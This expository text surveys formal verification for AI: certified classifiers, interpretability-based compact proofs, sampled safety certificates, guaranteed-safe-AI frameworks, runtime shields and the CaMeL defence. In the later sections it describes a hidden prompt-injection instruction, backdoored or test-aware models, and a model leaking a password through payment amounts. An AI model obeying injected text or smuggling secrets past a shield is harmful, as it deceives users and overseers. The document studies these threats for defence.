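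Smaller boxes are easier to verify but cover fewer sentences. On the disclosure question, Casadio and colleagues could verify 98% of very small cubes around single sentences, but these cubes contain few other sentences. Using a larger language model did not help. When they replaced Sentence-BERT with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, they could verify only about 12% of the boxes for the disclosure question and 25% for the medical ones. The larger model spread the variants of a sentence much further apart, which made the boxes far bigger.

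Training for robustness also changed how the classifier behaved on ordinary test sentences. For the disclosure question, it recognised 98.6% of genuine questions, up from 91.3%, but 85.0% of its detections were correct, down from 95.7%. A chatbot operator might accept the extra false detections, since telling users unnecessarily that the chatbot is a machine does little harm.

A few lines of ordinary code could give the same guarantee by answering "yes" whenever the 30 numbers lie in one of the boxes. The network is useful because it also recognises many sentences whose numbers fall outside the boxes, though without a proof.

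### How understanding a transformer shortens a proof

A different kind of proof concerns a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

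There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The number of inputs also grows exponentially with their length, so the approach fails for longer sequences.

Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement, to find shorter proofs. They found that the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more weight for each increase of 1 in its value, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. In the input 12, 33, 40, 7, the 40 gets more than 5,000 times the weight of the 33, so the model outputs 40.

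Their first shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input above, it covers sequences that contain the largest number, 40, the last number, 7, and copies of at most one other number from the input, such as 12, 12, 40, 7 or 33, 33, 40, 7. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the original input. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the worst possible order and reuses intermediate results, which reduces the work to about 34 million operations.

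Even shorter proofs deal with only two numbers at a time, so they have to bound parts of the calculation separately. This can combine cases that never occur together. Suppose the model's margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of two terms. If the largest number is 20, the terms are 10 and −8, and if it is 50, they are 0 and 2. The margin is 2 either way, but a proof that adds the minimum of each term, 0 and −8, gives a lower bound of only −8.

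Gross and colleagues reduced this error by splitting the second term into its average for each largest number and the remaining variation. They added the average to the first term before taking any minimum. In the example, this recovers the correct margin of 2. The effect on the real models was large:

| Proof | Operations, approximately | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
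| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time, with the averaging step | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

All these models were almost perfect, so the lower figures reflect looseness in the proofs. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Proofs of similar length gave better bounds when the model more closely matched the explanation the proof relied on. For example, one group of proofs assumes that attention depends only on the size of each number, and these proofs gave the best bounds on the models where that assumption was closest to true.

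### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations, and the leftover errors have no pattern that anyone can describe, so a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. If 100 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof can't use this smaller figure without showing that the positive and negative errors largely cancel.

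When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that determine attention in a single attention head, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, understanding the algorithm better would not be enough to produce short proofs for large models. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of bounding the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

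The proofs also give less assurance of safety than their length suggests. With a proved accuracy of 95.31%, the model might still be wrong on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and these could easily include a backdoor. If engineers only want to know the accuracy, a random sample gives a close estimate with far less computation than running the model on every input.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

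Compact proofs may be more useful for checking whether researchers have understood a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation of how a network works.

The program that computes the bound uses the explanation only as a hint, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this to settle a disagreement. Two earlier teams had studied small networks trained to combine permutations, meaning reorderings of a list, and had published different accounts of the algorithm. For lists of five items there are 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 pairs to combine. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof:

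1. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair, they calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. They bound the difference between the idealised network's scores and the real network's.
4. They count the pairs for which the margin is too large for that difference to overturn.

This approach applies the earlier argument about surrogates, with the idealised network as the surrogate. It proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and ran three times faster than trying every pair. The earlier explanations gave no useful bound. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the bounds too loose.

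The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of real language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a layer works in a transformer that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had instead checked what the layer does by running it on all 3,481 inputs.

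Each neuron in the layer computes the area of a thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. This is numerical integration, which nobody designed the network to do. For a possible answer c, the exact area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The area is largest when c is the right answer.

To check the explanation, Yip and colleagues bounded the gap between the rectangles and the curve. Calculating the bound takes time at most proportional to the number of weights and doesn't require running the network on every input. But they count a bound as meaningful if the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a low standard. Such a bound supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the network always adds correctly.

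### Certificates from sampled prompts

The zero-failure bound also applies to the largest language models. Testers need a way to draw prompts at random and a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful.

Suppose the procedure builds each prompt by randomly combining one of 500 dangerous requests with one of 200 introductions, such as a claim that the user teaches chemistry. If the model gives no harmful answer in 3,000 independent draws, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of its answers to such prompts are harmful. This bound also accounts for randomness in the model's answers, provided that each draw generates a new answer. It does not cover introductions outside the list, which an attacker could write.

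Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so testers may use another language model as the judge. If the judge catches at least a share s of harmful answers, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.1%/s. Testers can estimate s by running the judge on answers that people have labelled harmful. If it catches all of 100 such answers, s is at least 97% with 95% confidence, and the limit becomes 0.103%. The combined confidence is 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.

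The 100 answers must resemble the harmful answers that the tested model would give. Testers who have seen no failures have no such answers, so they have to take examples from other models or write their own. A judge that recognises crude instructions for making a poison might miss the same information in a polite, technical answer.

People don't always agree on the labels either. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators whether 290 altered sentences still belonged to their original category. Each thought that most did, but the two often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. A certificate should name the judge and the instructions it followed, since a different judge could lead to a different limit for the same answers.

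### Should powerful AI come with proofs?

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees for powerful AI than sampling can give. Juliano had already proposed in 2019 that learning systems should produce readable source code in languages that support detailed specifications, so that the program would be correct by construction. He also saw that this would take a lot of work, because every operating-system function and outside library the program uses would need a formal specification too.

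In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a similar approach that starts from a trained network. Engineers would extract the algorithm the network has learned, write it as a program, and prove that the program meets its requirements. The approach depends on methods such as MIPS, which have so far recovered programs only for small tasks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The framework does not require turning the network into a readable program.

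One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe has all three parts on a very small scale. A network controls a simulated drone with four rotors. The specification requires the drone to be stable, and a second network helps prove this by giving each state a number that works like stored energy. If the number keeps falling, the drone settles. The world model is a third network, trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. The benchmark's designers used a ReLU network because the equations contain trigonometric functions, which are harder for verifiers to handle.

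### Can anyone model the world and define harm?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs concern a description of the physical world, and that no description is accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the world. In the drone example, the ReLU network only approximates the equations, and the equations only approximate a real drone with worn rotors in gusty wind, so a proof about the network may not hold for the drone.

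Supporters of the framework can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can allow every wind speed up to 10 metres per second, and a proof then covers all of them. The drone can also measure the wind and land if the speed exceeds the limit. Engineers already use safety margins this way, and the approach works when a few measurable quantities determine the outcome. The margin reduces performance, because the controller has to be safe in conditions that may never occur. Someone also still has to show that the list of dangers is complete, since a model of the wind does not include bird strikes, for example.

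The reply is much weaker for a system that talks to people, because whether an answer does harm may depend on what the reader believes, what they do next and whom they tell. No known equations predict this, and a model of readers that included every possible reaction would rule out almost every answer.

Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. Even a narrow requirement, such as that a chatbot disclose that it is a machine, can be hard to specify. Casadio and colleagues ask whether a chatbot should disclose this when a user asks about its favourite food. Some people would say yes, because the question assumes that the chatbot can eat. If people can't agree on such cases, a formal definition will settle them arbitrarily, and a proof will guarantee only that the chatbot meets that definition.

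Engineers can often avoid a general definition by choosing a narrower requirement. In another competition benchmark, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid. Four types of property limit how far its predictions may violate the grid's rules, such as the rule that the power flowing in and out of each point must balance. Engineers have exact equations for these rules, but Kaulen and colleagues note that the changes in demand that the benchmark allows do not exactly match physical laws.

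Better AI could reduce the labour of writing proofs and might also propose world models and specifications. But people would still have to judge whether the models match the real world and the specifications match what they want, which no proof assistant can check. The framework therefore looks realistic for machines with known physics and clear limits, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

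### Verifying the program around the model

Engineers can get some guarantees without knowing anything about the model. A runtime shield is an ordinary program that checks each action a model proposes and blocks the ones that break a rule. Suppose a language model acts as an assistant that can pay bills, and every payment has to go through this function:

```python
def pay(account, amount):
    global remaining
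    if account in approved and 0 < amount <= remaining:
        remaining -= amount
        bank.send(account, amount)
```

The property to verify is that the assistant never sends more than 100 in a day. At the start of the day, `remaining` is 100. Each payment reduces `remaining` by the amount sent, and the condition prevents it from falling below zero, so the total can't exceed 100. A software verifier can treat `account` and `amount` as arbitrary values, so the proof holds for any model, including one with a backdoor or one that behaves differently during tests.

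The proof holds only if the assistant has no other way to reach the bank or change `remaining`. If it can run arbitrary commands on the same computer, it may be able to do both. The function must also handle one payment at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for 80 could both pass the check before either reduces `remaining`, and the assistant would send 160. These are ordinary software faults, which existing verification tools can look for.

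Casadio and colleagues suggest shielding a chatbot with a verified classifier, which checks each question first and sends dangerous ones to a simple program with fixed answers, so the language model never receives them. Any question inside a verified box is guaranteed to get the fixed answer. For other questions, the only evidence of protection is the classifier's test results. The classifier also sends some harmless questions to the simple program, which makes the chatbot less useful.

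### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

An assistant that reads e-mails or websites is also vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in the text, such as "forward all messages to this address", and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Training can make this less likely but gives no guarantee, because the model receives the user's instructions and the attacker's text in the same form.

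Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL to separate the two. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

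Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a document and e-mail the summary to Anna. The first model writes a program that reads the document, gets a summary from the second model, looks up Anna in the address book and sends the e-mail. If the document contains an instruction to write to someone else, the second model may follow it, but it can change only the summary. The program takes the recipient from the address book, so the attacker can't redirect the e-mail.

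If the user instead asks the assistant to write to whoever the document names, the recipient comes from untrusted text. The interpreter can block the e-mail or ask the user to confirm it. Blocking the e-mail prevents a legitimate task, and users who have to confirm many actions may stop reading the confirmation requests. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance, because the next step depends on what the document says. Someone has to write the rules for every tool, and the design needs extra calls to language models.

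The guarantee also depends on the interpreter and the tools, since a bug in either could let the attacker's text affect an action it should not control. The usual verification methods apply to the interpreter because people wrote its code and it is far smaller than a language model.

Neither design prevents harm from actions that the rules permit. The document's author can still make the second model write a false summary, and Anna will receive it from an address she trusts. The payment function will send 100 to an approved account even if the bill is fraudulent. A model could also leak a secret through permitted actions, for example by choosing amounts whose last digits spell out a password. Engineers can close that channel by allowing only round amounts, but only if they anticipate it.

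Shields are least useful when the text itself is harmful. A rule can prevent a model from sending an e-mail, but if the user asks for medical advice, the answer has to reach the user. For a shield to block dangerous answers, engineers would again have to rely on an unverified classifier or a person to identify them.
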